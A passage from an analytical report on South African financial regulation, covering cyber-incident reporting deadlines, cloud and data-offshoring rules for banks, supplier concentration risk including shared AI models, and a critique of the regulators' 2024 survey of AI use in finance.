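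If these defences fail, the bank depends on its monitoring. Logs might show the technician's account opening thousands of files at two in the morning. The supplier might notice the theft first, and the regulators expect contracts to make clear how suppliers report incidents to the bank. But Mabaso said the Prudential Authority had seen organisations go for years without knowing they had been hacked.

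By Saturday morning the bank's app is down and card payments are failing. The bank has to decide whether the incident is material, meaning it has or probably will have a severe and widespread impact on the bank's operations, its customers or the wider financial system. An attack that stops most customers from making payments would clearly qualify, but one that shuts down a single regional office might not.

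During the consultation on reporting, which opened in September 2025, institutions asked for a more objective test. The consultancy ITLawCo suggested thresholds for customers affected, money lost or hours of downtime, and Absa suggested a severity matrix. According to Moonstone, the regulators declined because an incident that is material to one institution may not be material to another. That is a good argument against using the same number for every institution, but a threshold set as a share of an institution's customers would adjust to its size. With a fixed threshold, though, a bank might be tempted to estimate its losses at just below it.

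A larger gap is that the reporting rules set no deadline for deciding whether an incident is material. The bank has 24 hours to notify the regulator, but that period starts only when it classifies the incident as material. The bank reports on the regulators' form when it detected the incident and which criteria it used, so a supervisor can see how long it took to decide. But if the bank decides that an incident is not material, it doesn't have to submit the form, and the supervisor may never learn of the decision.

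In this case the bank classifies the attack as material at noon on Saturday. It must notify the Prudential Authority through the regulator's Umoja portal by noon on Sunday, because weekends and public holidays count toward the deadline. It must also give preliminary information on how the attack began, what type it was, whether a third party was involved and which weaknesses the attackers used.

The Banking Association South Africa and others doubted that this was realistic, since a bank knows little on the first day of a crisis and some of what it believes will be wrong. Some asked for 48 hours, or for only business hours to count. The regulators kept the deadline but accepted best-efforts answers that the bank can update later. They also said that the people containing the attack should not be the ones who write the report. A large bank can manage that easily enough, but a small one may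 have only two or three people who understand what happened, and they will be busy containing the attack.

The regulators still refused to give small institutions more time or a simpler form, so proportionality matters less here than in any other part of the rules. They reasoned that an attack on a small institution may not spread to others but can seriously harm its customers.

Within 14 calendar days of the first notification, the bank must describe the attack's root cause and its impact, including the data the criminals accessed, the service disruption and the financial losses. It must also explain what it has done to prevent a repeat and how it communicated with customers and supported them. The Banking Association questioned whether some of these customer details belonged in a report on an IT incident, and the FSCA answered that it could not separate operational failures from their effect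 on customers. The final investigation report is due on a date the bank agrees with the regulator.

If the same supplier serves four other banks, each of them must judge whether the attack is material to it and, if so, send its own report. The supplier cannot report for them all. This creates duplicate work, but because the form includes questions about third parties, the Prudential Authority might notice that five banks have the same problem. It would notice sooner if all five classified their incidents promptly.

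The bank may also have to notify other regulators. If the criminals took personal information, data protection law may require a separate notification, and operators in the payment system may have to report to the SARB's National Payment System Department. The bank cannot send the same document to all of them.

Meanwhile the bank restores its systems from backups, trying to meet its own recovery targets. Its recovery site protects well against a fire or power failure at the main site, but less well against ransomware, which can travel along the network connection between the two sites. A bank that copies its files to the second site every few minutes may also copy the encrypted versions. An annual restoration test is valuable partly because it can reveal such problems before an attack does.

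Afterwards, the IT standard requires the bank to find and fix the root cause, and to use the lessons when it next reviews its resilience plan. In this case, the bank might need to change how every supplier logs in, not only the one that lost a password.

The deadlines in this example became binding under the two standards only on 1 September 2026, when the regulators issued the final reporting form with the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority's *Joint Communication 5 of 2026* (2026). The IT standard had required notification since November 2024 but left the form and timing for the regulators to determine, which took them more than 21 months. Mabaso had already mentioned a template with the 24-hour deadline in 2025.

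Directive 2 of 2019 already required banks to report material IT and cyber incidents, as Mondaq's *New SARB Directive Reporting On Material Information Technology AndOr Cyber Incidents* describes. The Prudential Authority now intends to withdraw that directive. For banks, the new form is mostly a more detailed version of the old obligation. It is a bigger change for insurers and pension funds, which the directive did not cover.

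### Evidence that banks comply

The Prudential Authority has measured compliance largely through institutions' own reports. By early 2025 it had sent them an annual cybersecurity questionnaire, aligned with the coming standard, for three years, and Mabaso said it would keep using this method. She described the results as "still a self-assessment" and said the regulator would consider using outside assurance providers to validate them.

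This affects how much weight to give the finding that IT governance is the sector's most mature area and new technologies the least. Governance is probably the easiest area for a bank to rate itself highly in, because it can point to a policy, a committee and board minutes. It is harder to tell from a questionnaire whether the policy works. The low rating for new technologies is more believable, since institutions have little reason to understate their abilities to a supervisor. That rating also suggests that banks' controls are weakest in the area that includes AI.

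The Prudential Authority issued no surveys on operational, IT or cyber risk in 2025, to give institutions time to fix gaps they already knew about. This reasoning has some merit, because the same few specialists often answer the questionnaires and repair the systems. A bank that reported weak access controls in 2024 may also need more than a year to replace them, so surveying again too early would mostly have produced the same answers.

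But the cybersecurity standard took effect in the middle of that year. The regulator has survey answers from before the standard and will have more from the questionnaires it plans for 2026/27, but it has none from the period in between. If the new answers are better, it will be hard to tell whether institutions improved when the rule became binding or a year later. Institutions also adopted a good deal of AI in the meantime, so the existing answers are most out of date on AI, which was already the least mature area.

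The loss is greatest for smaller institutions. Supervisors have frequent contact with the five large banks and can ask them about their IT directly. They know less about a small insurer or mutual bank, and a questionnaire may be their only detailed account of its IT in a given year. A shorter survey, limited to the gaps that institutions had promised to close, would have taken up less of the institutions' time and shown whether they were keeping those promises. The regulator still had other sources in 2025, including incident reports from banks and its discussions with boards about suppliers. The IT standard also allows it to ask any institution for information or assurance on compliance.

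During the year, Prudential Authority staff also observed simulations, in which managers work through an imaginary crisis. Watching a simulation gives better evidence than a questionnaire because the supervisor sees what people do. Most of the simulations took place at larger institutions, so staff learned little about smaller ones. The authority found that boards were more involved than before, but that thresholds for escalation were unclear and few real suppliers took part.

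When escalation thresholds are unclear, staff are unsure when a problem is serious enough to pass to senior managers or the board. In the ransomware example, an engineer who saw strange activity at two in the morning might wait until Monday to mention it. The bank would then classify the incident late, and the 24-hour deadline would start late too. Because the regulators decided not to define materiality in numbers, banks need clear thresholds of their own, and the simulations suggest that some lack them.

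The absence of suppliers is a problem because a bank that plays its supplier's role in an exercise will tend to assume that the supplier is available. The real company may be dealing with many other customers at the time. The IT standard already requires joint recovery tests with linked service providers where applicable. The finding does not prove a breach, because a management exercise is not a technical recovery test, but supervisors have good reason to ask those banks for the results of their joint tests.

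Enforcement provides little further evidence, since the annual report doesn't describe any penalty as being for poor cybersecurity or IT. The cybersecurity standard had been in force for only ten months when that reporting year ended, and an investigation can easily take longer. The regulators also treat incident reports as confidential, so the public cannot see how many banks have reported attacks or how quickly.

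The outages that the Prudential Authority attributed to weak change management raise the question of whether the banks complied with the IT standard, which had legally required an "effective IT change management process" since November 2024. A process weak enough to cause a material outage is hard to call effective. However, a bank can follow the rules and still have an outage, and supervisors may have dealt with the weaknesses privately.

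## Cloud services, data held abroad and reliance on a few suppliers

The Prudential Authority also linked the 2025 outages to weak oversight of suppliers. Those suppliers include cloud companies, which rent out computing power, storage and software over a network. Using a foreign cloud company often involves data offshoring, or storing or processing data outside South Africa. But a bank can use the cloud without offshoring by renting from a company's data centre in Johannesburg, and it can offshore data without the cloud by keeping records on its own machines in London.

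Banks may use cloud services and hold data abroad if they follow the rules. The binding cloud rules date from 2018. The 2025 communication gave banks no new duties, although the press presented it as part of a tightening.

### The 2018 directive and the 2025 communication

Directive 3 of 2018, the Prudential Authority's *Cloud Computing and the Offshoring of Data* (2018), took effect on 1 October 2018. It sets 13 requirements for banks and also obliges them to give the regulator information about their material cloud and offshoring arrangements. The Prudential Authority's *G5/2018 Guidance Note on Cloud Computing and Data Offshoring* (2018) explains at much greater length how a bank might meet each requirement. The note alone does not bind banks, but under the directive they must read the two together. A bank that ignored the note would probably have to show that it had complied another way.

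The FSCA and Prudential Authority's *Joint Communication 2 of 2025* (2025), a three-page document dated 25 July, applies to every kind of financial institution except Lloyd's of London and local branches of foreign reinsurers. It aims to inform institutions of "measures that may be considered" and gives its advice under the heading of recommended best practice. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) also read it as a statement of best practice ahead of a joint standard.

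| Subject | Directive of 2018, for banks | Communication of 2025, for nearly all institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Board-approved data strategy | Must have one | Could have one |
| Policy on cloud use and offshoring | Must have one | Could have one |
| Security and availability of data | Must take all reasonable measures | Should take all reasonable measures |
| Due diligence on strategic investments | Must carry it out | Regulators expect it |
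| Contract | Must be documented and legally binding | Should consider whether it is enforceable |
| Supervisors' access to information | Arrangements must not obstruct it | No mention |
| Contingency plans | Must have them | No mention |
| Data after a contract ends | Must remain usable and portable | No mention |

For a bank, each recommendation in the communication repeats a requirement of the directive in the same or weaker terms. The regulators did not withdraw the directive, so banks still have to comply with it. A bank that read only the newer communication would miss some of its most important duties, including those on supervisors' access and contingency plans.

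The communication matters more to insurers and investment firms, because the regulators had published nothing on cloud computing for them before. The regulators also used it to tell all institutions that, during 2025 and 2026, supervisors would build up their ability to examine cloud and offshoring risks, as part of ordinary supervision.

The regulators also announced that they were developing a binding joint standard on cloud computing and offshoring. They referred to the FSCA's regulation plan of July 2024, so the project was at least a year old by then. The latest plan came out on 3 July 2026, according to Moonstone's *COFI at the heart of FSCA’s 2026 regulation plan* (2026), and Launch Base Africa's *South Africa’s Fintechs Face a Wave of New Data and Open Finance* (2026) gives its timetable for the standard. Technical work continues until March 2027, and the first public consultation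 follows in the year to March 2028. The plan runs to March 2029 but gives no date for submitting the standard to Parliament, so banks will probably not have to comply with it before the end of the decade.

A separate joint standard on outsourcing may arrive sooner. The FSCA (2024) listed third-party outsourcing among its new projects, and Launch Base Africa expects the standard to be finished in 2028/29, after two rounds of consultation. But the trade news site FAnews described the timeline as "up in the air", and the FSCA calls its own dates a broad estimate. Clyde & Co's *The FSCA has published its three-year Regulation Plan* (2026) also lists joint standards on governance and operational resilience among the priorities. The same small group of officials may have to write several of these standards.

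The delay matters less for banks than for other institutions, because banks already have the directive. Insurers have no binding rule specifically on the cloud, although a binding joint standard on outsourcing from 2024 covers some of the same issues.

Banks may also need permission from other parts of the central bank. The Prudential Authority's directive does not require a bank to get approval before moving data. But the South African Reserve Bank (2020) required firms that report foreign-exchange transactions to apply formally to its Financial Surveillance Department before using the cloud or offshoring data, and it decided each case separately. In March 2025 it also consulted on rules for payment firms (South African Reserve Bank, *Cloud computing and data offshoring in the national payment system*, 2025). A bank that moves its payment systems abroad could therefore have to satisfy three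 parts of the central bank.

### From choosing a supplier to leaving it

Suppose a bank wants to move its customers' account records to a cloud company with data centres in Ireland. It must first judge how material the service is. At the extremes, the Prudential Authority considers public information on a bank's own private cloud low risk and core banking services in a public cloud abroad high risk. The bank's judgement affects how closely it must examine the supplier, how strongly it should encrypt the data and whether it must report the arrangement. Account records are clearly material. Materiality is harder to judge when a service starts out storing marketing brochures and later holds loan applications. To catch such changes, the bank should keep an up-to-date risk assessment and register of what data it has and where.

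A bank should carry out due diligence before it signs a contract. It should write a business case that weighs costs against benefits, and it should not move to the cloud only because it is cheaper. It should examine the supplier's security and governance, and check whether the supplier can handle the bank's expected growth in transactions. The guidance also recommends a list of reputable candidates, so that the bank has possible replacements if its chosen supplier fails. A medium-sized bank can hardly inspect every data centre of a global company, so in practice it will rely heavily on independent audit reports, which the guidance accepts.

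The contract should state that the bank owns the data and specify where the supplier may keep it, including copies and backups. It should also name the tasks that the supplier may subcontract and leave the supplier liable for them. Finally, it should bar the supplier from cancelling because the authorities have stepped in to rescue or wind down the bank. Without this term, a cloud company worried about unpaid bills could switch off a struggling bank's systems while the authorities were trying to keep its accounts open.

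Supervisors need access to banks' data wherever it is held. The guidance tells banks to include this right in their contracts with suppliers, along with the right to visit the supplier's premises where necessary. If a bank cannot produce data on request, for any reason, the Prudential Authority may ask it to end the relationship with the supplier. This threat is credible if the supplier runs a document archive, but much less so if it runs the accounts of two million customers, because the bank could not leave quickly without harming the people the regulator is supposed to protect.

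Once the records are in Ireland, Irish and European law apply to them in addition to South African law. South Africa's data protection law requires adequate protection for personal information at its destination when it leaves the country. The bank should also find out whether foreign authorities can seize or read the data. Under the guidance, the supplier should tell the bank if they do, even when the seizure is lawful. But a foreign court may forbid the supplier from doing so, and a contract with a South African bank would not override that order.

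Encryption is a better defence against seizure. If the bank encrypts the records before sending them to the supplier and restricts access to the keys, a foreign court that obtains the supplier's disks gets data it cannot read. This works well for an archive but less well for a live system, because software normally has to decrypt data to calculate interest on an account or answer a customer's question, and the readable data is then on the supplier's computer. The bank must also keep the keys safe, since losing them means losing the records.

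Investigations are also harder in a shared cloud, because one bank's records may be mixed with other customers' data and spread over servers in several countries. The guidance therefore tells banks to agree in advance who keeps which logs and for how long. Without such an agreement, a bank hit by ransomware might find that the supplier had already deleted the evidence.

Finally, the bank has to plan how to leave its cloud supplier. The directive requires data to remain usable, readable and portable after the contract ends, and the guidance adds that a bank should avoid depending on one supplier as far as feasible. It should also test its ability to move the service elsewhere or bring it back in-house. Moving the data is usually easier than moving the software. A bank might copy its account records in a week but need two years to rewrite software built with one cloud company's tools.

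A bank needs a recovery plan for sudden outages, with targets for downtime and data loss that the supplier has agreed to. An exit plan is of little use in an outage because the bank has hours to respond, not months. Under the guidance, banks should review contingency plans for outsourced work at least once a year.

### What boards and returns revealed about suppliers

The Prudential Authority had an opportunity to check these controls in 2025, when it made third-party risk its focus topic. It announced the topic on 14 April in *Prudential Communication 1 of 2025*. Boards then presented their approach at annual supervisory meetings, covering strategy, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and the termination of services. Local oversight committees could take the board's place at branches of foreign banks. Institutions without a meeting answered a survey on the same subjects.

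The South African Reserve Bank's *Third-Party Risk Management and Strategic Partnerships Observation Report* combines findings from meetings and a survey without stating how many institutions took part in each. The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-assessment, while in a meeting a supervisor can ask a director, for example, what would happen if the bank's main cloud company failed that night. The report says that "most" institutions had formal contracts with clauses on matters such as data protection, but it does not make clear how many institutions that was or whether anyone checked the contracts.

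In the findings, larger banking groups had stronger governance and had built supplier risk into their wider risk management. Medium and smaller banks, including foreign branches, had weaker contracts, had not properly defined how much supplier risk they would accept, and depended on a few key suppliers. This is to be expected because small banks have less bargaining power and fewer lawyers, which may also make it harder for them to improve their contracts.

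The regulator's main concerns across the financial sector included simplistic due diligence, inadequate exit planning and supervisors' limited access to suppliers' information. The 2018 directive covers all three for banks. The access problem may lie mostly outside banking, because the report mentions missing access rights at insurers and market infrastructures. But if any bank has the same problem, it has probably been breaking a binding rule for years, and the regulator would not need a new standard to act.

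Institutions that relied heavily on one or a few suppliers had particular difficulty with very large cloud companies. The observation report concludes that concentration risk is "unavoidable" in many areas because South Africa has so few providers.

Some partnerships were also hard to end. The report includes joint ventures, licensing deals and "banking-as-a-service", in which a bank supplies accounts or payments that another company sells under its own name. For example, a supermarket chain might offer savings accounts through a bank. The customers know the supermarket, the bank holds the deposits, and the two companies' systems exchange data all day. To end the partnership, the companies would have to decide who keeps the customers and separate their systems without losing anyone's money, so a standard termination clause won't be enough.

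The annual outsourcing returns support what boards told the regulator, and they depend less on how well a director presents. According to the Prudential Authority's *Annual Report 2025/26*, the returns showed heightened concentration risk because institutions continued to rely on a few suppliers, and in some niche markets institutions struggled to find substitutes. The regulator did not name the suppliers or publish their percentage shares. It can presumably count how many banks list the same supplier, which no individual bank can do.

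Counting only direct suppliers could still miss banks' shared reliance on a subcontractor. For example, three banks might list three different software firms that all run on the same cloud. The South African Reserve Bank found that market infrastructures gave little thought to such "fourth parties", the suppliers of their suppliers.

The observation report states on its first page that it is for information only and does not contain supervisory expectations. But its last page lists four things that institutions "are therefore expected to" do, including addressing systemic concentration proactively. Banks will probably treat these as expectations despite the disclaimer. The item on concentration is also odd, because a bank can reduce its own dependence on a supplier but cannot control how many other banks use that supplier.

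### Why good contracts do not protect the system

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Five banks each handle a fifth of a country's payments. Each uses a different cloud company, and each company has a 2% chance of a two-day outage in any given year. Then a company with a 1% chance of such an outage enters the market, and all five banks switch to it.

| Invented example | Five separate suppliers | One better supplier |
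|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular bank has an outage in a year | 2% | 1% |
| Average number of bank outages per year | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all five banks have an outage in the same year | About 1 in 310 million | 1% |

Each bank has halved its own risk of an outage, and its board can truthfully tell the supervisor so. Outages are also half as common overall. But the chance that all five banks are down at once has risen from almost zero (0.02 to the fifth power) to 1%, and their outages would now fall on the same two days.

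Whether this trade-off is bad depends on how much more harm outages do when they hit five banks at once rather than one at a time. If one bank is down, shops can still take cards from the other four, and many customers have a second account or can borrow from a relative. Nobody can lend them money electronically when all five are down, and the cash machines don't work either. The harm from a joint outage is therefore likely to be far more than five times the harm from a single one.

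The example exaggerates the contrast. Real cloud companies do not fail independently, since they may share power supplies, network cables and software. Large ones also divide their services into regions, so an outage need not reach every customer. These facts make the effect smaller but do not reverse it.

Exit plans have the same weakness. Suppose all five banks name the same fallback supplier, and it has spare capacity for only one of them. Each plan would pass a supervisor's review if read alone, but four of the five would not work in a real failure.

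### AI models as suppliers behind suppliers

AI may make a bank depend on companies it has never dealt with. For example, a bank might buy software for handling complaints from a firm in Cape Town. The software sends each complaint to an American AI company's model, which runs on computers rented from a cloud company. The bank has a contract only with the Cape Town firm. A competitor that bought different software from a firm in Durban might depend on the same model, and if that model failed, both banks' complaints desks would stop at the same time.

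Using such a model can also count as offshoring. The directive defines offshoring as storing or processing data abroad, so sending one customer's complaint to a model that runs in the United States appears to count, even if the AI company deletes the text a second later. A bank that tracks only where it stores its data would miss this.

The 2018 rules were not written with the problems of changing AI suppliers in mind. Account balances should stay the same when a bank moves its records to another cloud company, but a new AI model will answer some questions differently from the old one. The bank therefore has to test the new model on its own cases and perhaps rewrite the instructions it gives the model. The directive's portability clause protects the bank's data, but the bank normally has no right to take the model with it. An open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to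 download, reduces dependence on the supplier because the bank can keep a copy. The bank then needs suitable computers and people who can run the model, so it may still depend on the same cloud companies.

Banks that use the same model can make the same mistakes. If eight banks screen payments with one model, criminals who find a kind of fraud that the model misses can commit it at all eight. This involves no outage or breach of contract by a supplier, so outage reports and outsourcing returns might not reveal the common cause.

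### Supervising companies that the regulator does not license

The Prudential Authority influences foreign cloud and AI companies mainly through the banks that buy from them. It can insist on contract terms, examine a bank's controls and, as a last resort, ask the bank to leave a supplier. This approach works less well with the largest suppliers because they are the hardest to replace. The Digital Frontiers Institute's *Prudential Supervision* lists the usual obstacles for supervisors, including limited audit rights, data that crosses borders and a market dominated by a few global companies.

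Some jurisdictions give their authorities direct power over suppliers. According to Forvis Mazars' *Prudential Regulation Authority priorities 2025/26*, the UK Treasury can designate a company as critical to the financial system, which brings it under the financial regulators' oversight. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has a similar aim. The law firm TLT says British firms must also keep a register of their material third-party arrangements and submit it every year.

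The South African directive and communication create no such power over suppliers. The South African Reserve Bank's payments consultation defined a "critical service provider" by its importance to a payment firm, not to the country. A South African version of the British regime could be worth having, but it would have less influence over global cloud companies, because South Africa is a much smaller market than Britain or the European Union and easier for them to leave. They would still have some reason to cooperate, since the five largest banks are presumably important local customers.

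The Prudential Authority would not need new powers over suppliers to require banks to name important subcontractors and AI models in their outsourcing returns. It could then calculate what share of the country's card payments depends on each company. A loan worth at least 10% of a bank's core capital already counts as a "large exposure" and is subject to special rules, because one borrower's failure could damage the bank, but no comparable measure exists for suppliers. A hard limit on reliance would be impractical where banks have only two or three suppliers to choose from, but even a rough measure would help supervisors identify which supplier's failure to prepare for.

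They could then prepare for it with all the affected banks by running a joint exercise in which the five large banks and their common supplier work through a two-day outage. This would expose the problem of five banks relying on one fallback. The supplier would have to take part, and few suppliers did in the 2025 simulations. Foreign supervisors could also help, since some already examine these companies. During 2025/26 the committee that oversees the Prudential Authority dealt with cooperation agreements with authorities in several countries, including the United States and China, but the annual report does not mention whether the agreements cover technology suppliers.

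### Should banks have to store data in South Africa?

The Prudential Authority's guidance tells banks to avoid keeping data in places where the law or political instability could prevent supervisors from reaching it. The Authority has no general rule requiring banks to keep their data in South Africa, which would be stricter.

The best argument for local storage is that South African courts and supervisors could enforce access to the data without asking another government. Local storage would also protect banks if a foreign government ordered its companies to stop serving them, or if damage to undersea cables cut the connection. Mark Walker of IDC told Mawson in 2025 that data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data about its people and businesses, had become a big issue.

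But an American court may still be able to order an American company to hand over data it stores in Johannesburg. A local storage rule could also make banks more reliant on a few suppliers, by excluding those that have no data centre in South Africa. All the banks' data would then depend on the same national power grid. Smaller banks would lose access to some cheaper services, and any bank could lose access to AI models that run only abroad, because using them involves processing data there.

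South African banking groups also have subsidiaries elsewhere in Africa. If every African country adopted the same rule, a group would have to run separate systems in each country where it operates. This would be expensive and would multiply the work of an already understaffed security team.

A complete ban on offshoring would therefore probably do more harm than good. It would be easier to defend a narrower rule that let banks store and process data abroad but required them to keep an up-to-date copy of their critical records in South Africa, encrypted with keys they control. Supervisors could then reach the records whatever happened overseas, and the bank would know what it owed each depositor. But the copy would not keep card payments running unless the bank also had software in South Africa that could use it.

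## The survey of AI use in South African finance

The Prudential Authority's main source on which banks use AI, and what they use it for, is a survey it ran with the FSCA. Banks' outsourcing returns list their suppliers but do not show this. In its annual report, the Prudential Authority said the two regulators ran the survey because they knew too little about how institutions were adopting AI and managing its risks. They wanted the answers to inform a consultation paper, which became the discussion paper of December 2026.

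The best-known result is that 52% of banks use AI. It rests on the answers of 21 banks.

### How the regulators ran it

The survey ran for about two months from 21 October 2024. It was voluntary and open to firms in every part of the financial sector, and about 2,100 responded. The regulators published the results on 24 November 2025, and the annual report mistakenly gives that month as the date of the survey itself. Malinga repeated the error in July 2026, reporting that the regulator had conducted the survey over the past year, although the responses were by then about 20 months old.

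The Prudential Authority's published questionnaire has 24 questions. Most ask firms to tick boxes or give ratings, and the last six invite written answers. None asks about AI agents, which is understandable for 2024. More surprisingly, none asks which company supplies a firm's AI, whether a person checks the AI's decisions, or whether the AI has ever caused a loss. The answers therefore give regulators no systematic way to learn whether several banks depend on the same model.

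The published list also omits the question behind the 52% figure, whether a firm uses AI at all, so readers cannot see how the regulators worded it. The wording matters because the survey report is inconsistent about what counts as AI. It adopts the OECD's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce predictions, content or decisions, but its "traditional AI" category also includes systems that follow fixed rules. For example, one bank might report a rule that blocks card payments from countries the customer has never visited as AI, while another bank with the same rule might not. The regulators warn that firms may understand AI terms very differently.

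At least one survey question contains an obvious mistake. It asks firms to estimate how much the whole South African market would invest in AI in 2024, and the highest option is more than R2.5 trillion, which is over a quarter of the banking sector's assets. The regulators presumably meant billion. None of the main findings depends on this question, but the mistake suggests that nobody tested the form very carefully.

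### Who uses AI

Overall, 220 respondents, or 10.6%, said they used AI, but the rate differs widely by type of firm. The table combines the Prudential Authority's counts of respondents with the more exact percentages that Mawson reported from the discussion paper. Where the regulators gave no count of users, the count is calculated from the percentage.

| Type of firm | Respondents | Using AI | Share |
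|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 21 | 11 | 52.4% |
| Payment providers | 54 | 27 | 50% |
| Pension funds | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Investment institutions | 1,107 | 120 | 10.8% |
| Insurers and insurance brokers | 744 | 59 | 7.9% |
| Lenders other than banks | 102 | 8 | 7.8% |

(The users add up to 228, eight more than the official total. The regulators don't explain the difference, which is too small to change anything here.)

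The overall rate of 10.6% barely reflects AI use by banks, because they sent in about 1% of the responses. If all 21 banks had used AI, the overall rate would have risen only to about 11.1%. Investment and insurance firms sent in about 90% of the responses, so any figure for "the sector" mostly reflects their answers.

Even the 7.9% figure for insurance is misleading. South Africa has 158 registered insurers, yet 744 respondents fall under insurance, so at least 586 of them must be something else, mostly brokers, which sell policies and may have only a handful of staff. If all 59 AI users in this group were registered insurers, they would make up 37% of the country's insurers, but if they were all brokers, the survey would have found no insurer using AI.

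The figure for pension funds rests on three funds. Only 22 answered, out of more than 5,000 in the country.

### What one bank's answer can change

The survey report at one point describes all 21 banks as AI users, but its charts for banks that use AI are based on 11, or 52.4%. Mawson also reported that 61.9% of banks, or 13 of 21, either used AI or planned to within a year. With only 21 banks, one bank's answer changes these percentages by about five points.

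| Result for banks | Published share | Count | With one more bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 52.4% | 11 of 21 | 57.1% |
| Use AI or plan to within a year | 61.9% | 13 of 21 | 66.7% |
| Planned to spend over R30 million in 2024 | 45% | 5 of 11 | 55% |
| Use no explainability method | 9% | 1 of 11 | 18% |

The statement that banks lead the sector also depends on one answer. If one of the 11 banks that reported using AI had said no, the rate for banks would have been 47.6%, below the 50% for payment providers. Payment providers lead, at 72.2%, if firms planning to adopt AI within a year are included. It would be safer to conclude that about half of the banks and half of the payment providers that answered used AI, and that other firms used it much less.

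It is also unclear how many banks did not respond. The survey report counts 67 banks in the country, while the Prudential Authority's annual report lists 26. The higher number presumably includes mutual and cooperative banks, and perhaps foreign banks' representative offices. If the 21 respondents all came from the 26, five banks did not respond, and the true rate of AI use was between 42% (if none of the five used AI) and 62% (if all of them did). If they came from the 67, the range is 16% to 85%.

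It is unclear whether the banks that did not respond would have raised or lowered the result. Firms that use AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it, which would make the published rate too high. But the regulators also suspect that some large and complex organisations missed the deadline because they needed internal approval to respond, and those are the most likely to use AI.

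### Uses and spending

Firms rated the importance, or "materiality", of the AI they used in each part of their business as low, medium or high. Of the 11 banks, five rated traditional AI high in retail banking, five in sales and marketing, three in operations and IT, and three in risk and compliance. Among all 220 firms that used AI, operations and IT received the most high ratings, from 18% of firms.

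The survey report misreads these top ratings as the share of firms that use AI in each area. The form had no option for "we don't use it here", so firms that didn't use AI in an area seem to have chosen "low". For example, 86% of all firms that use AI rated it low in commercial banking, and most of those firms are investment managers or brokers that have no commercial bank. Medium and high ratings together are therefore a better guide to AI use. Nine of the 11 banks rated AI's importance in retail banking as medium or high, about twice as many as the report's 45% suggests.

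When asked about particular tasks, banks mainly named fraud detection, customer chatbots, productivity and product development. They also use, or want to use, machine learning to group similar customers or transactions, and to verify identities as a check against money laundering. Firms across the sector use generative AI mostly for office work, such as taking minutes, reviewing documents and writing marketing material, though a few mentioned risk scoring. Errors in risk scoring can do much more harm than errors in minutes, because a wrong score can lead a lender to refuse a customer a loan.

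The questions on tasks are seriously flawed because they cover what a firm is "currently using or planning to use" without separating the two. A bank that has scored loan applicants with machine learning for five years gives the same answer as one that hopes to start next year. The published results therefore can't show how many banks already let AI influence credit decisions, which is probably what a supervisor most wants to know.

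The spending figures have a similar timing problem, because firms reported what they intended to invest in AI in 2024, but the survey opened with only ten weeks of the year left. Half of the 220 firms using AI put the amount below R1 million. Of the 11 banks, five expected to spend more than R30 million, one between R21 million and R30 million, and two less than R1 million.

In their announcement of the results, *Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority release report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the regulators wrote that "more than half of bank respondents" planned to invest over R20 million. That is true of the banks that used AI (six of 11), but those six were 29% of the 21 banks that responded. The regulators also described "a steady increase in AI usage", which a first survey cannot show because there are no earlier results to compare it with.

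R30 million is also a low threshold for a bank. The five largest banks average more than R1.6 trillion in assets each, and for them the top band could mean R31 million or a hundred times that. The band doesn't separate banks from other firms very well either, since about 24 investment institutions were also in it.

### Benefits, risks and barriers

Banks saw the greatest benefit of traditional AI in fighting fraud and money laundering, and of generative AI in dealing with customers. According to Mawson, nine in ten banking and lending institutions named fraud detection and money-laundering checks as benefits. But the answers reflect firms' opinions of AI more than its results, because the question was how beneficial AI is "or could be", and no firm had to report how much fraud its software had stopped or how many legitimate payments it had blocked.

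The mix of respondents also distorts these ratings. Only 17% of AI users gave the top score to AI's benefits for managing credit risk, but most of these firms do not lend money. The same result would be surprising for a group of banks, since lending is their main business.

Among users, 37% rated data privacy as a critical risk, and the same share said this of data security and of cybersecurity. Reputational damage followed at 25%, and hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that generative AI can produce, at 24%. Only 15% rated outsourcing and dependence on technology suppliers as critical, although the Prudential Authority made suppliers its focus topic the following year.

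The consultancy ITLawCo takes this as a sign that firms underestimate the risks of other companies' models, and some probably do. But a broker that pays monthly for a writing assistant can replace it in a day, so it is right to consider the dependence minor. Each firm was also rating the danger to itself, not the danger of many firms losing the same supplier at once.

Of the AI users surveyed, 82% named data protection and privacy law as a legal barrier to using AI, and 54% named the joint standard on cybersecurity, which would not take effect for more than five months. Prudential legislation was named least often, at 28%. The regulators replied that data protection was less a constraint than a necessary safeguard for customers. That is reasonable, but it does not tell a bank how it may use customers' records when training a model.

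The most common non-legal barrier was a skills shortage, at 53%, followed by transparency and explainability (41%) and a lack of data (39%). Moonstone's *FSCA and PA publish comprehensive study into AI use in financial sector* adds that limited budgets, old systems and competing priorities held back smaller firms in particular.

All these percentages come from the 220 firms that had adopted AI despite any barriers. The published figures on barriers leave out the roughly 1,850 firms that had not, which would be best placed to explain what stops a firm from using AI. For example, the figures would exclude both a broker with no use for AI and a bank that abandoned a lending model because it could not explain it.

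The regulators' announcement and the annual report also list "regulatory uncertainty" among the constraints, but the questionnaire did not offer that as an answer. Some firms may have written it in under "other". The closest listed option was "lack of standards", which 25% ticked. This is weak evidence that banks are waiting for clearer rules before they use AI.

### How firms govern their AI

The governance results also cover only the firms that use AI. The regulators relied heavily on these results in the discussion paper. Mawson reported that they concluded there that governance "has not yet kept pace" with adoption.

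| Arrangement specific to AI | Share of the 220 users | Firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 68% | 150 |
| Data governance | 55% | 121 |
| A named person responsible | 50% | 110 |
| Ethical guidelines | 48% | 106 |
| Board oversight | Just under 30% | 65 |
| Model development, validation and monitoring | 28% | 62 |
| Explainability requirements | 23% | 51 |

About one in five users had ethics officers or a central AI committee.

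The low figures for board oversight and validation may partly reflect the survey's wording. The question covered only controls "specific to" AI, so a bank that validates its fraud-detection model under the same rules as all its other models could truthfully leave the validation box empty. Moonstone notes that many institutions rely on their existing risk management in this way. The survey does not distinguish them from firms that do not test their AI at all.

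The other difficulty is that banks make up only 5% of the firms behind these percentages. The overall figure for board oversight of AI could be just under 30% whether all 11 banks had it or none did. A small investment firm that uses AI to summarise research has little need for a board committee to oversee it, but it counts as much in the total as a bank with ten million customers.

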